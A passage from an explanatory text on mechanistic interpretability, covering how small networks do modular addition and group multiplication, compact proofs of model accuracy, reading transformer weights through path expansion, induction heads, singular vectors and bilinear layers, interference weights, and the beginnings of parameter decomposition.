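On very small tasks, running the network on every input gives such a guarantee. An explanation is useful here if it gives the guarantee with less computation. Researchers have tried to use explanations this way on networks that do arithmetic and similar tasks. Different teams had already explained some of these networks in different ways.

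### Adding on a circle

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 113 × 113 possible pairs. The networks first memorised these pairs and learned to add new pairs only thousands of epochs later, a delay known as grokking.

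The trained network places each number on a circle. For a frequency k, it represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. It then needs the angle of the sum, which follows from two identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The attention and MLP layers compute these products. For each possible answer c, the final matrices multiply the results by the fixed numbers cos(wc) and sin(wc) and add them:

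cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c))

This value goes into the logit of c. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the logit peaks when c equals a + b modulo 113.

With one frequency, the right answer scores only slightly higher than some wrong answers. If k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 changes the angle by 14 × 8/113 = 112/113 of a turn, so it scores 0.998 and the right answer scores 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the answer that is wrong by 8 scores only 1.40.

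The evidence for this algorithm is of three kinds. In the table, "loss" is the error that training minimises.

| Source of evidence | Finding |
|---|---|
| Weights | The embedding matrix contains only six sizeable frequencies, including the five above |
| Weights | The matrix from neurons to logits is almost exactly a sum of ten waves, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies |
| Activations | Along the ten directions that this matrix reads, cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)) explains 93% to 98% of the variance |
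| Activations | For 433 of the 512 neurons, a quadratic formula in sines and cosines of one frequency explains over 85% of the variance |
| Ablation | Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits raises the loss, while removing everything else lowers it by 70% |
| Ablation | Keeping only the ten directions halves the loss, while removing them makes the network worse than guessing |

The weights alone show that the network represents both the input numbers and the answers as sine and cosine waves. The evidence that it adds the angles between those two stages comes from running it. The researchers could run all 12,769 possible inputs, so no neuron would appear inactive just because the data lacked the inputs that activate it. However, they did not explain how a layer of ReLU neurons produces the products of sines and cosines.

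*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) finds the same identities in a very different kind of network, image-generating models that learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two types of transformer to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other always gave both numbers the same attention. The embeddings of both formed circles, but only the network with ordinary attention used the algorithm above, which Zhong and colleagues call Clock. The other network averages the two points on the circle:

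½[cos(wa) + cos(wb)] = cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2)

The sines follow the same pattern. The midpoint therefore lies on the line at angle w(a + b)/2, and its distance from the centre depends on a − b. The MLP layer doubles the angle, which gives the logit of the Pizza algorithm:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The Pizza algorithm needs only an absolute value, which two ReLU neurons can compute as |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z), whereas the Clock algorithm has to multiply its inputs.

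The Pizza algorithm works poorly on pairs of numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 and the midpoint of 2 and 8 are both the centre, so the algorithm can't distinguish these pairs, although their sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers, no pair is exactly opposite, but some are close. Using several circles with different frequencies reduces the problem. When the researchers kept only one circle in the Pizza network, its accuracy was 32.8%, and with three it was 91.4%. The Clock network's accuracy with three circles was 100%.

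The embedding weights form circles in both networks, so a researcher who looked only at those weights might assume that both networks use the same algorithm. Zhong and colleagues distinguished the algorithms by running the networks. In the Pizza network, the correct answer's logit depended strongly on a − b. When they isolated one circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in that network's logits, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

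*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem identifies a number from its remainders after division by several other numbers. In the network, each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and the right answer is the one that all the groups share. Frequency 14, for example, hardly separates answers that differ by 8, but the other frequencies separate them. Whether two networks use "the same algorithm" depends partly on how much detail the description includes.

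### Three accounts of group multiplication

A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone. One example is S₅, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. A network trained on S₅ takes two rearrangements, x and y, and has to output xy, the rearrangement equivalent to applying y and then x. Modular addition is also a group task, with rotations of a circle as the operations.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks represent each operation g by a matrix ρ(g), with ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(xy), so that multiplying the matrices combines the operations. The logit of an answer z is then the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(xyz⁻¹), where z⁻¹ undoes z. The trace is largest when xyz⁻¹ changes nothing, which means z = xy. In the 4 × 4 representation of S₅ that their main network used most, the trace is the number of objects left in place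 minus 1, so it is 4 for the right answer and at most 2 for any other. For rotations, the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found is a special case.

The weights support this account. The main network's embedding matrices had rank 17, out of a possible 120. That matches the 16 entries of a 4 × 4 matrix plus one for a simpler representation, which records whether a rearrangement takes an odd or even number of swaps. Removing the 4 × 4 version of ρ(xy) from the neurons' activations raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55. As with modular addition, however, the researchers did not fully explain how ReLU neurons multiply matrices.

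In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander and colleagues studied the same task and proposed a different algorithm. They noticed that a neuron's input weights are nearly constant on cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a subgroup divides the group. In S₅, one block contains the 24 rearrangements that move object 2 to position 5. The neuron's two inputs cancel when xy is in its block. Otherwise the neuron can fire, which favours answers outside the block.

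*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found that the matrices in the first account shuffle a small set of vectors, called a ρ-set. For the 4 × 4 representation of S₅, the smallest ρ-set has five vectors, which act like the five positions. The circuit then has a neuron for each of the 25 combinations of an object and a position.

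Take the neuron for object 2 and position 5. Suppose y moves object 2 to position i, and x moves whatever is in position j to position 5. Then xy moves object 2 to position 5 exactly when i = j. The neuron's activation is:

ReLU(vⱼ − vᵢ)

Here v₁ to v₅ are five numbers that all 25 neurons share. When the neuron fires, it lowers the logit of every answer that moves object 2 to position 5. (We can ignore a further term that is the same for all answers.)

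If the five numbers are all different, a short argument shows that this circuit is always right:

1. Five neurons can lower the logit of any given answer, one for each object.
2. For the right answer, i = j in all five, so none of them fires.
3. For a wrong answer, i ≠ j in at least one, so at least one of the five values vⱼ − vᵢ is not zero.
4. Each of v₁ to v₅ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign across the five neurons, so the five values add up to zero. At least one is therefore positive, and that neuron lowers the wrong answer's logit.

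The argument covers all 14,400 pairs without running any of them. It also shows what the earlier accounts had left out.

| Account | What it got right | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Matrices (Chughtai and colleagues) | Each neuron's weights are combinations of the entries of one representation's matrices | Which combinations the neurons use, and how the ReLU step works |
| Cosets (Stander and colleagues) | Input weights are constant on blocks and cancel for one block of products | How strongly a neuron fires otherwise, its exact output weights, and how neurons work together |

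Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's weights for one input have the form in their account exactly when both earlier observations hold. Their account adds a description of how the weights within a neuron, and the different neurons, fit together. It also explains why networks in the earlier results learned one 4 × 4 representation of S₅ much more often than another of the same size. The smallest complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the common representation and 100 for the rarer one.

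Ablation-style experiments had not settled whether the coset explanation was correct. Stander and colleagues intervened on their networks and got results consistent with it. But Wu and colleagues ran the same interventions on a network for which the explanation can't be true, and those results were also consistent with it.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed a stricter test of explanations. They write a program that computes a lower bound on a model's accuracy from its weights, and they prove that this bound never exceeds the true accuracy. The length of the proof is roughly the amount of computation the program needs. A program that always returns 0% gives a very short proof but an uninformative bound, while a brute-force program that tries every input gives the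 exact accuracy but the longest proof. A good explanation should allow a proof that is much shorter than brute force and still gives a bound close to the true accuracy.

They trained 151 transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layer, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its attention relative to the others by about 3.44. If the largest number is 40 and the others are all 39, the 40 gets 3.44/(3.44 + 3) = 53% of the attention. If the others are all 37, it gets 93%.

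Brute force has to check 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, inputs. The cubic strategy checks only inputs with at most three different numbers. For example, on the input 12, 50, 7, 30, the model predicts 50 over a particular wrong answer if a certain sum, with one term for each number, is positive. Apart from effects of position, this sum is the average of the sums for 12, 50, 12, 30 and 7, 50, 7, 30, so if the model gets both of those right, it also gets the original right. The program therefore checks only combinations of the largest number, the last number and one other, of which there are fewer than 64³ = 262,144. To account for position, it assumes the least favourable order for each combination.

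Shorter strategies rely more on the explanation. Because attention depends almost entirely on a number's size, the program can group all sufficiently small numbers together and assume the worst case for them.

| Proof strategy | Guaranteed accuracy (average) | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Cubic | 95.31% | 2²⁵ |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| Sub-cubic, with a simplified attention matrix | 67.5% | 2²² |
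| Sub-cubic, without first separating averages from deviations | 34.9% | 2²¹ |

The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and its bound is less than five percentage points weaker. The bounds weaken quickly for proofs that use even fewer operations.

Gross and colleagues describe a proof as a worst-case ablation, in which they assume that each unexplained part takes whatever value would do the most harm. This avoids an arbitrary choice of replacement value but makes the bound pessimistic. The bounds still reflect how well the explanation fits. Some of the proofs treat the matrix that sets the attention scores as a single simple pattern. Among proofs of the same type, the bound tended to be better for models in which this approximation was more accurate.

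The main obstacle is small errors with no known structure. Suppose a proof leaves out 1,000 terms, each of size 0.01. If their signs are random, they typically add up to about 0.3. But if the proof can't rule out that they all have the same sign, it has to allow for an error of 10. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they simplified each of the matrices that make up the attention scores separately. The actual error was small, but the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger, which made the bound trivial.

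Deeper networks have more places where such errors can build up. The researchers suspect there is often no short, human-readable reason why errors cancel, which would make short proofs impossible even for well-understood models. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens.

### What the bounds say about the rival accounts

Wu and colleagues applied this test to 100 networks trained on S₅. Their program first builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and calculates how far the right answer's logit is above the others. It then calculates an upper limit on how much the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones. If the right answer leads by 5 in the idealised network and the differences can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must also be right. The idealised network's lead is the same for every pair of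 inputs, so the program needs to run that network only once.

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Cosets | 0% | not reported |
| ρ-sets | 50.4% | 0.75 s |

The coset account gave no useful bound for any network. Wu and colleagues also report that they couldn't get a nontrivial bound from the matrix account alone, which is unsurprising because that account doesn't explain the ReLU step.

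The average of 50.4% is misleading because the bound was close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for the rest. Many of the proofs failed because neurons that should have shared the same five numbers did not, or because some of the 25 combinations had no neuron. Among the 55 networks with neither defect, the average bound was 91.7%. The failed proofs therefore revealed a gap in the researchers' understanding. The observations behind the two earlier accounts would not have revealed it on their own, because all the networks fit them.

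A bound of 0% is weaker evidence against an explanation than a tight bound is for it, because turning an informal explanation into a program involves many choices. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions for the coset program may have been needlessly pessimistic.

### The MLP layer as an integral

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, used a similar approach to explain the MLP layer in Pizza networks. They found that each neuron has its own phase φ, an angle by which its input wave is shifted. Its output wave is shifted by almost exactly 2φ. Because the phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle, adding up the neurons approximates an integral:

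∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

To see why, let u = w(a + b)/2 + φ. The second cosine becomes cos(2u − w(a + b − c)), which splits into a cosine part and a sine part. The sine part integrates to zero over a full turn, and the integral of ReLU(cos u) · cos 2u is ⅔. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to a sum that approximates the integral. The neurons thus double the angle without multiplying their two inputs.

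This explanation gives an upper bound on the approximation error that holds for every a, b and c and takes one short calculation per neuron. The ReLU splits into a linear half and an absolute-value half, and the bound applies to the absolute-value half. The curve's slope there is never more than 2, so each rectangle's error is at most twice the distance from the neuron's sample point, integrated over the rectangle's width. For the four frequencies of one network, the bound was 48% to 70% of the integral's average size, while the actual error was only 3% to 5%. Yip and colleagues attribute the difference to partial cancellation between neighbouring errors, and they don't know how to calculate this cancellation efficiently. The bound covers only this sum, not the accuracy of the whole network.

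The work also found that the logits of this supposed Pizza network fit the Clock formula (R² = 0.98) better than the Pizza formula (R² = 0.86). This happens because most neurons also carry a weaker wave with twice the main frequency, which supports the right answer for near-opposite numbers, where Pizza's signal almost vanishes. Zhong and colleagues had also noticed circles with doubled frequencies, but considered them unimportant because they gave only 16.7% accuracy on their own. The contribution of these circles becomes clear only when they are combined with the main circles.

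### Why a proof of accuracy can fit several mechanisms

A proof of accuracy doesn't establish which mechanism a network uses, because different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. The brute-force proof requires no description of a mechanism. For the network that Yip and colleagues studied, someone could prove accuracy by showing that the logits are close enough to the Clock formula, even though the MLP layer doubles an angle as in Pizza.

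The proof also doesn't establish that the explanation is true. The program that Wu and colleagues wrote must return a valid bound even when given a false explanation, though the bound may be looser.

Requiring a short proof narrows the choice of explanations, because a program can only skip work by using regularities that are in the weights. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which assesses interpretability methods by criteria from the philosophy of science, holds that a useful bound generally requires a causal explanation of how the model works. But that explanation doesn't have to be unique. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 valid proof strategies for the same models, with different simplifications. If a network computes its answer in two ways, a short proof may rely on one and only limit how much the other could hurt performance. A tight, short proof is therefore strong evidence that an explanation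 describes real structure, but not that the explanation is complete.

### Circuits with guarantees

Researchers can also prove that a circuit behaves like the full model, whether or not the model is accurate. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses programs for verifying neural networks to find circuits in vision models with three types of guarantee:

- The circuit agrees with the model on every input in a continuous region, not just on a sample.
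- The agreement holds for a whole range of values in place of the removed parts.
- The circuit is minimal in a precisely defined sense.

A simple verifier tracks the range of values that each neuron can take. Neuron B from the first section computes ReLU(x₃ + x₄ − 1). Suppose the inputs can be fractions, with x₃ between 0 and 0.8 and x₄ between 0 and 0.1. The value inside the ReLU is then at most −0.1, so B is off throughout the region and can be removed safely. If x₃ can reach 1, that value can reach 0.1, and B is no longer guaranteed to be off. In the experiments, the circuits had substantially stronger robustness guarantees than circuits found by standard search methods. The guarantees apply only within the chosen regions, and other circuits may also agree with the model there.

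Finding a minimal circuit can take a great deal of computation. A graph with 100 edges has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible subsets, which is too many to check them all. Removing one edge at a time, as ACDC does, takes far fewer checks but may miss the smallest circuit. Suppose edge A is enough on its own, and edges B and C are enough together. A search that tests A first will delete it and then have to keep both B and C. No single edge can be removed from the result, but A alone would have been a smaller circuit. This search still needs a separate proof for each edge it tests, which would mean 3.88 million proofs for a graph the size of CodeLlama-13B's.

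## How much can be read from the weights of a transformer?

Researchers could read the weights of the logic and arithmetic networks because they could label the inputs and outputs. A transformer's inputs and outputs are also labelled, since it takes in tokens and produces scores for tokens. In a very small transformer, researchers can multiply the matrices between input and output and read the result as a table relating input tokens to output scores. In a larger one, most matrices connect one unlabelled vector to another, and superposition adds connections that have no use.

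### Expanding a model into paths

Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with attention layers but no MLP layers. Take a model with one such layer. Let E be the embedding matrix, U the unembedding matrix and tᵢ a vector that has a 1 for the token at position i and 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. Multiplying out the layers, a step called path expansion, gives the logits for the next token:

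logits(i) = U·E·tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aₕ(i, j) · (U·OVₕ·E) · tⱼ

The first term is the direct path from embedding to unembedding, and each head h adds a path of its own. The fractions Aₕ(i, j) come from scores that expand in the same way:

scoreₕ(i, j) = tᵢᵀ · (Eᵀ·QKₕ·E) · tⱼ

Both matrices in brackets have a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The first shows how an attended token affects the likelihood of each next token, and the second shows how strongly one token attends to another. Together, they describe patterns of three tokens. In one model, for example, "K" attends to an earlier "Israel", which makes "nes" more likely to come next, as in "Knesset".

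With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues therefore claim to understand these models only as one understands a large database: they know how to look things up, but nobody can keep the contents in mind.

The tables also don't show how tokens compete for attention. Suppose "K" gives "Israel" a score of 4 and each of ten other tokens a score of 0. After the softmax, "Israel" receives 85% of the attention. If the text also contains a token with a score of 8, its share falls to 2%. If the OV matrix does nothing with the higher-scoring token, that token's only effect is to switch off the "Knesset" pattern. A researcher who looks up only "Israel" and "K" would miss this. To tell whether it matters, they would need to know which tokens occur together.

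Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to summarise a whole table. An eigenvector of U·OV·E is a combination of tokens that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scale factor. If the eigenvalue is positive, attending to that combination raises the logits of the same combination, which is a form of copying. A random matrix has about as many positive as negative eigenvalues, but in one of their one-layer models, 10 of the 12 heads had mostly positive ones.

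This is good evidence of copying, but it isn't proof. Consider a vocabulary of two tokens:

| | Attend to token 1 | Attend to token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the logit of token 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Effect on the logit of token 2 | −2 | −1 |

The eigenvalues of this matrix are 1 and 2, both positive, yet attending to token 2 lowers its own logit.

### Induction heads

In a model with two attention layers, a second-layer head can read what a first-layer head has written. Induction heads depend on this. Suppose a text has already contained "Durs" followed by "ley", and "Durs" has just appeared again:

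1. At the first "ley", a first-layer head attends to the previous token and adds a record of "Durs" to the vector for "ley".
2. At the second "Durs", a second-layer head searches for tokens whose record matches "Durs", and finds "ley".
3. The second-layer head attends to "ley" and raises its logit.

In the expanded score of the second-layer head, the matching step is a single term:

tᵢᵀ · (Eᵀ·QK₂·OV₁·E) · tⱼ₋₁

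To score position j, an induction head compares the current token with the token before j. A model with one attention layer can't do this, because its attention scores depend only on the current token, the token at j, and their positions.

The measure that pointed Elhage and colleagues to such pairs of heads was:

‖QK₂·OV₁‖ / (‖QK₂‖ · ‖OV₁‖)

Here ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of M's squared entries. If the first head writes only in directions that the second ignores, the measure is zero. They subtracted the value expected for random matrices and found a few second-layer heads that read strongly from one first-layer head, which attends mainly to the previous token.

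The size of this connection doesn't show that the heads match and copy tokens. If they do, the matching term and the OV matrix should both have mostly positive eigenvalues, and they did in all the induction heads. This result fits the heads' behaviour on repeated random tokens.

The original diagram of these connections was wrong. Because of a bug, the researchers' software computed a different quantity, which happens to respond strongly to induction heads and filter out other connections. The corrected diagram still shows the link to the previous-token head, but it also shows two of the induction heads reading from a head that attends to the last several tokens. The two-step mechanism is therefore real but incomplete, even in this small model.

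In larger models, MLP layers and greater depth make it much more complicated to identify induction heads from weights, so *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines them by their behaviour on repeated random tokens instead. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) describes that behaviour as prefix matching (the search) followed by copying.

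Olsson and colleagues then tested what induction heads contribute to in-context learning, which they measured by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In small attention-only models, removing these heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. They did not run these ablations on their largest models, so the evidence there is mostly correlational.

In another experiment, Olsson and colleagues tested the mechanism that Elhage and colleagues had read from the weights. If induction heads need a second layer only for information about the preceding token, a one-layer model given that information should be able to form them. They changed the architecture so that each head could mix a token's key, the vector compared with other tokens' queries, with the key of the token before it. One-layer models then developed in-context learning that they otherwise lacked,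 and deeper models developed it earlier in training.

The behavioural definition of induction heads covers heads that do different things on ordinary text. One head in a 40-layer model scored 0.85 on prefix matching but 0.20 on copying, and helped translate between English, French and German. In GPT-2 small, the induction heads of the indirect-object circuit pass on the position of a name. Neither the two-layer mechanism nor the random-token test would have revealed these roles.

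### Singular vectors

Tables of token pairs are too large to read in full, so researchers also split matrices into a smaller number of parts. Singular value decomposition writes an OV matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

OV·x = Σₖ σₖ · (rₖ · x) · wₖ

Each piece measures how much of the input x lies along a direction rₖ, multiplies that amount by a strength σₖ, and writes the product along a direction wₖ. If rₖ · x is 2 and σₖ is 3, the head writes 6 units along wₖ. A head that works in 64 dimensions has at most 64 such pieces.

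Researchers often label a direction in a language model's weights by multiplying it by the unembedding matrix and listing the tokens with the highest scores. In 2022, Dar and colleagues interpreted GPT-2's parameters by projecting them onto the vocabulary in this way. They tested the approach by translating the parameters of a fine-tuned classifier into another model that had only been pretrained, which produced a classifier without further training. The same year, Millidge and Black projected singular vectors and found that many of them gave lists of related tokens. They also deleted individual singular vectors from the weights, which affected the logits of related tokens much more than those of unrelated ones.

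A list of tokens can be misleading for a vector in the middle of a model, because later layers may transform the vector before it reaches the output. A deletion experiment includes the effect of those layers.

In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile and colleagues apply singular value decomposition to CLIP's image encoder. CLIP places images and text in a shared space, so they can compare a singular vector with phrases instead of single tokens. Their algorithm approximates each vector with a combination of phrases, because the nearest single phrase may capture only part of its meaning. With one phrase, a vector for "a red apple" might be labeled only "apple" or "red". The algorithm adds one phrase at a time, giving priority to phrases that account for the unexplained part of the vector and resemble those already chosen.

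The analysis concentrated on the last four layers, which have 16 heads each and 64 vectors per head, for a total of 4,096 vectors. The strongest vector of one head combined "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds". The strongest vector of another combined "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter".

The tidiness of these lists is weak evidence that the phrases describe the vectors well, because the algorithm favors phrases that resemble each other. Gentile and colleagues separately measured how well the phrases reconstruct the vectors. They also changed the strengths of chosen vectors, which reduced the model's reliance on misleading cues, suppressed unsafe content and improved classification without retraining. The interpretations needed no images, but measuring the effect of an edit requires running the model on some.

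Another limitation of singular vectors is that the rₖ are always at right angles to each other, as are the wₖ, while features in superposition are not. Suppose a head reads two features, a and b, whose directions are 60 degrees apart, and writes each back along its own direction. The singular vectors of its matrix are then a + b, with strength 1.5, and a − b, with strength 0.5. Neither represents a single feature, even though the head treats the two features separately.

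### Bilinear layers

Singular vectors can describe an MLP layer's input weights or its output weights, but they can't describe the nonlinear step in between. A bilinear MLP layer makes this step easier to analyze. Each of its neurons multiplies two weighted sums of the input and applies no ReLU:

hₖ = (aₖ · x)(bₖ · x)

To study one output direction, let cₖ be the amount that neuron k contributes along it. The layer's total output in that direction is:

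Σₖ cₖ (aₖ · x)(bₖ · x) = xᵀQx

The symmetric matrix Q depends only on weights. If its eigenvectors are qₘ and its eigenvalues are λₘ, then:

xᵀQx = Σₘ λₘ (qₘ · x)²

Each eigenvector is an input pattern that raises the output if its eigenvalue is positive and lowers it if its eigenvalue is negative. For a single neuron that computes x₁ · x₂, the result is:

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

With both inputs on, the terms are 1 and 0, so the output is 1. With only one on, both terms are ¼ and cancel, so the output is 0. The eigenvectors therefore show how the neuron computes an AND. One contributes to the output when either input is on, and the other cancels that contribution when only one is on.

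Pearce and colleagues proposed this analysis in 2024 and found that a few eigenvectors often accounted for much of an output. They used the eigenvectors of image classifiers to construct adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model answer wrongly. The researchers designed these inputs from the weights and then ran the model on them, so the examples' success is causal evidence that the eigenvectors' patterns matter.

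The method requires a model with bilinear layers, so it can't be applied directly to an existing model with ReLU neurons. It also requires an output direction worth studying. An image classifier has one for each class, but in the middle of a language model, a researcher has to find them first, for example by training a sparse autoencoder on activations.

### What a weight connects

Researchers already knew from vision models that interpreting a weight requires labels at both ends. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, compare weights to the instructions of a compiled program. An instruction that adds two registers is hard to interpret without knowing what the registers hold. They therefore labelled the neurons of InceptionV1 with images generated to activate them strongly. With these labels, the weights into one car detector showed that it responds to windows above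 wheels.

Transformer weights are harder to read because the axes of the residual stream have no special meaning. As Elhage and colleagues point out, rotating the whole stream and adjusting every matrix that reads from it or writes to it would change the numbers in those matrices but not the model's outputs. A single entry in such a matrix therefore has no meaning by itself, but a product of matrices that runs from token to token, or from neuron to neuron, stays the same under the rotation.

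Multiplying through an MLP layer is riskier. Voss and colleagues often multiplied the weights of several layers together, ignoring the nonlinear steps. This helped them see that one neuron responds to an absence of colour at its centre. The method failed for boundary detectors, which respond to a change from fine to coarse texture in either direction. The weights for the two directions cancelled, so the boundary detectors appeared to have no connection to detectors of fine texture two layers back.

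The absolute value in the Pizza algorithm, ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z), shows the same problem. If we ignore the ReLUs, the total weight from z to the output is 1 − 1 = 0, even though the output depends only on z.

### Useful and useless connections in a toy model

Even with labels at both ends, some connections would not be meaningful. In the earlier example with five features at 72-degree intervals in two dimensions, a network has to pass each feature through unchanged. Multiplying its input and output weights gives 25 virtual weights. The task needs the five that connect each feature to itself, which are all 1. The other 20, called interference weights, are 0.31 or −0.81 and exist only because the features share two dimensions.

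Olah and colleagues trained a larger version with 100 features in 20 dimensions twice, from different random starts. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, but an interference weight in one network gave no information about the same weight in the other.

The useful weights in this network are easy to pick out because they are the large ones. The researchers therefore trained another network, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, in which each output depends on a mixture of inputs. In that network, the useful weights and the interference weights overlapped in size, so no size cutoff could separate them.

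Olah and colleagues considered two definitions of interference. One compares the observed weights with the weights the model would have if it had enough room to store them separately. The other counts a weight as interference if removing it doesn't raise the loss. Both require too much computation to apply to every connection in a large model. Measures that need less computation, such as a connection's average contribution, missed many useful weights but were better at finding those that reduced the loss most. Olah and colleagues describe all these results as very preliminary.

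Interference weights still influence what the network does, and some researchers suspect they are one cause of adversarial examples. Olah and colleagues think studies of a model's aims can probably ignore these weights, but they aren't fully convinced. They think whether the weights can be ignored may be the central question for understanding whole models.

### Measuring connections in a trained transformer

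*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* applies the second definition to the one-layer transformer with the large weight from "IN" to "utions". Turner and colleagues replaced the transformer's MLP layer with a transcoder plus an error term, then calculated all the virtual weights between tokens, positions, transcoder features and output logits. There are about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times the model's 2.9 million parameters.

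They scored the weights in two ways. A weight's effectiveness estimates how much removing it would change the model's output, measured by KL divergence. For a weight w that leads directly to a token's logit, the formula is:

effectiveness = ½ · w² · average of [s² · p(1 − p)]

Here s is the activation at the start of the connection, and p is the probability the model gives to the token at its end. The average is taken over a large sample of text, so the measure needs data.

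Suppose s is always 1. A weight of 3 towards a token with a probability of 0.0001 has an effectiveness of about 0.00045. A weight of 1 towards a token with a probability of 0.3 has an effectiveness of 0.105, more than 200 times as much. The larger weight has little effect because the rest of the model already makes its token very unlikely.

A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the researchers remove it. In the second case above, removing the weight raises the loss by 0.79 when its token is right and lowers it by 0.21 otherwise, so the weight is helpful only if its token is right more than 21% of the time. Because many weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, Turner and colleagues needed a billion tokens to estimate the helpfulness of a sample of weights.

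There were helpful and harmful weights at every size. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is harmful and about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness instead of size brings up sensible capitalised continuations, including the final "E" of "ACETYLCHOLINE". But for a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights already lead to pieces of Chinese characters, and sorting by effectiveness changes little.

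Large weights can also cancel each other. One feature is active at line breaks in computer code, yet its largest positive weights come from positions in the text. Position affects the feature both directly and through attention, and the two contributions add up to a nearly constant amount. Negative weights from other kinds of white space determine when the feature is active.

Effectiveness only partly separated helpful weights from harmful ones. Nearly all the weights with the highest effectiveness were helpful, and within each type of connection, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. In the middle of the range, helpful and harmful weights were mixed.

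Turner and colleagues then removed the least effective weights and measured the loss on new text. The original model's loss was 3.38 nats per token (a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms).

| Virtual weights removed | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

A rise of 0.011 nats means the model's typical probability for the right token falls by about 1%. Removing the smallest weights instead of the least effective ones did far more damage.

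However, removing 70% of the virtual weights leaves about 99 million, roughly 34 times as many as the model has parameters. A better measure of interference is unlikely to reduce this number much, because 47.6% of the weights in a random sample were helpful on average. Many of these help very little, and the researchers estimate that keeping 2.4% of the weights would preserve 90% of the total helpfulness. That is still about 8 million connections for a one-layer model, and the estimate doesn't account for the effect of removing many weights at once.

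These removals also differ from edits to the model itself. A virtual weight is a product of matrices that thousands of other connections share, so deleting the link from "IN" to "utions" in the original parameters would change some of those too.

Turner and colleagues suspect the main problem is the choice of units. For example, if the model treats all the tokens that end a word alike, a single connection from that group could replace thousands from individual tokens. Their transcoder also contains several polysemantic features. They suggest looking for units in which most connections are useless, and they expect some interference even if those units are pieces of the weight matrices.

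## Can a trained model's weights be split into parts that each do one job?

Parameter decomposition is a family of methods that split a network's weights into parts and treat those parts as the units of analysis. Its starting point is that a network doesn't use all its weights on every input. Some belong to neurons that are off, and a matrix has no effect on activations at right angles to the directions it reads. The methods look for parts with four properties:

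- The parts add up to the original weights.
- The network needs only a few of them on any one input.
- Each part is simple.
- Removing the unneeded parts, in any combination and to any degree, leaves the output unchanged.

The earlier network that stores five features in two dimensions has a 2 × 5 input matrix. Singular value decomposition splits it into at most two pieces, which mix the features. Parameter decomposition can use five parts, one for each feature's column. If only the third feature is present, the other four columns multiply zeros, so removing any of them doesn't change the output.

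### From whole networks to rank-one matrices

Braun and colleagues introduced the first of these methods, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in 2025. Each part was a full set of weights for the network. For each input, the method used gradients to estimate how much each part mattered, kept the few that mattered most, and ran the network with only those. Training adjusted the parts until this reduced network matched the original network's output, while other loss terms kept the parts simple and made them add up to the original weights.

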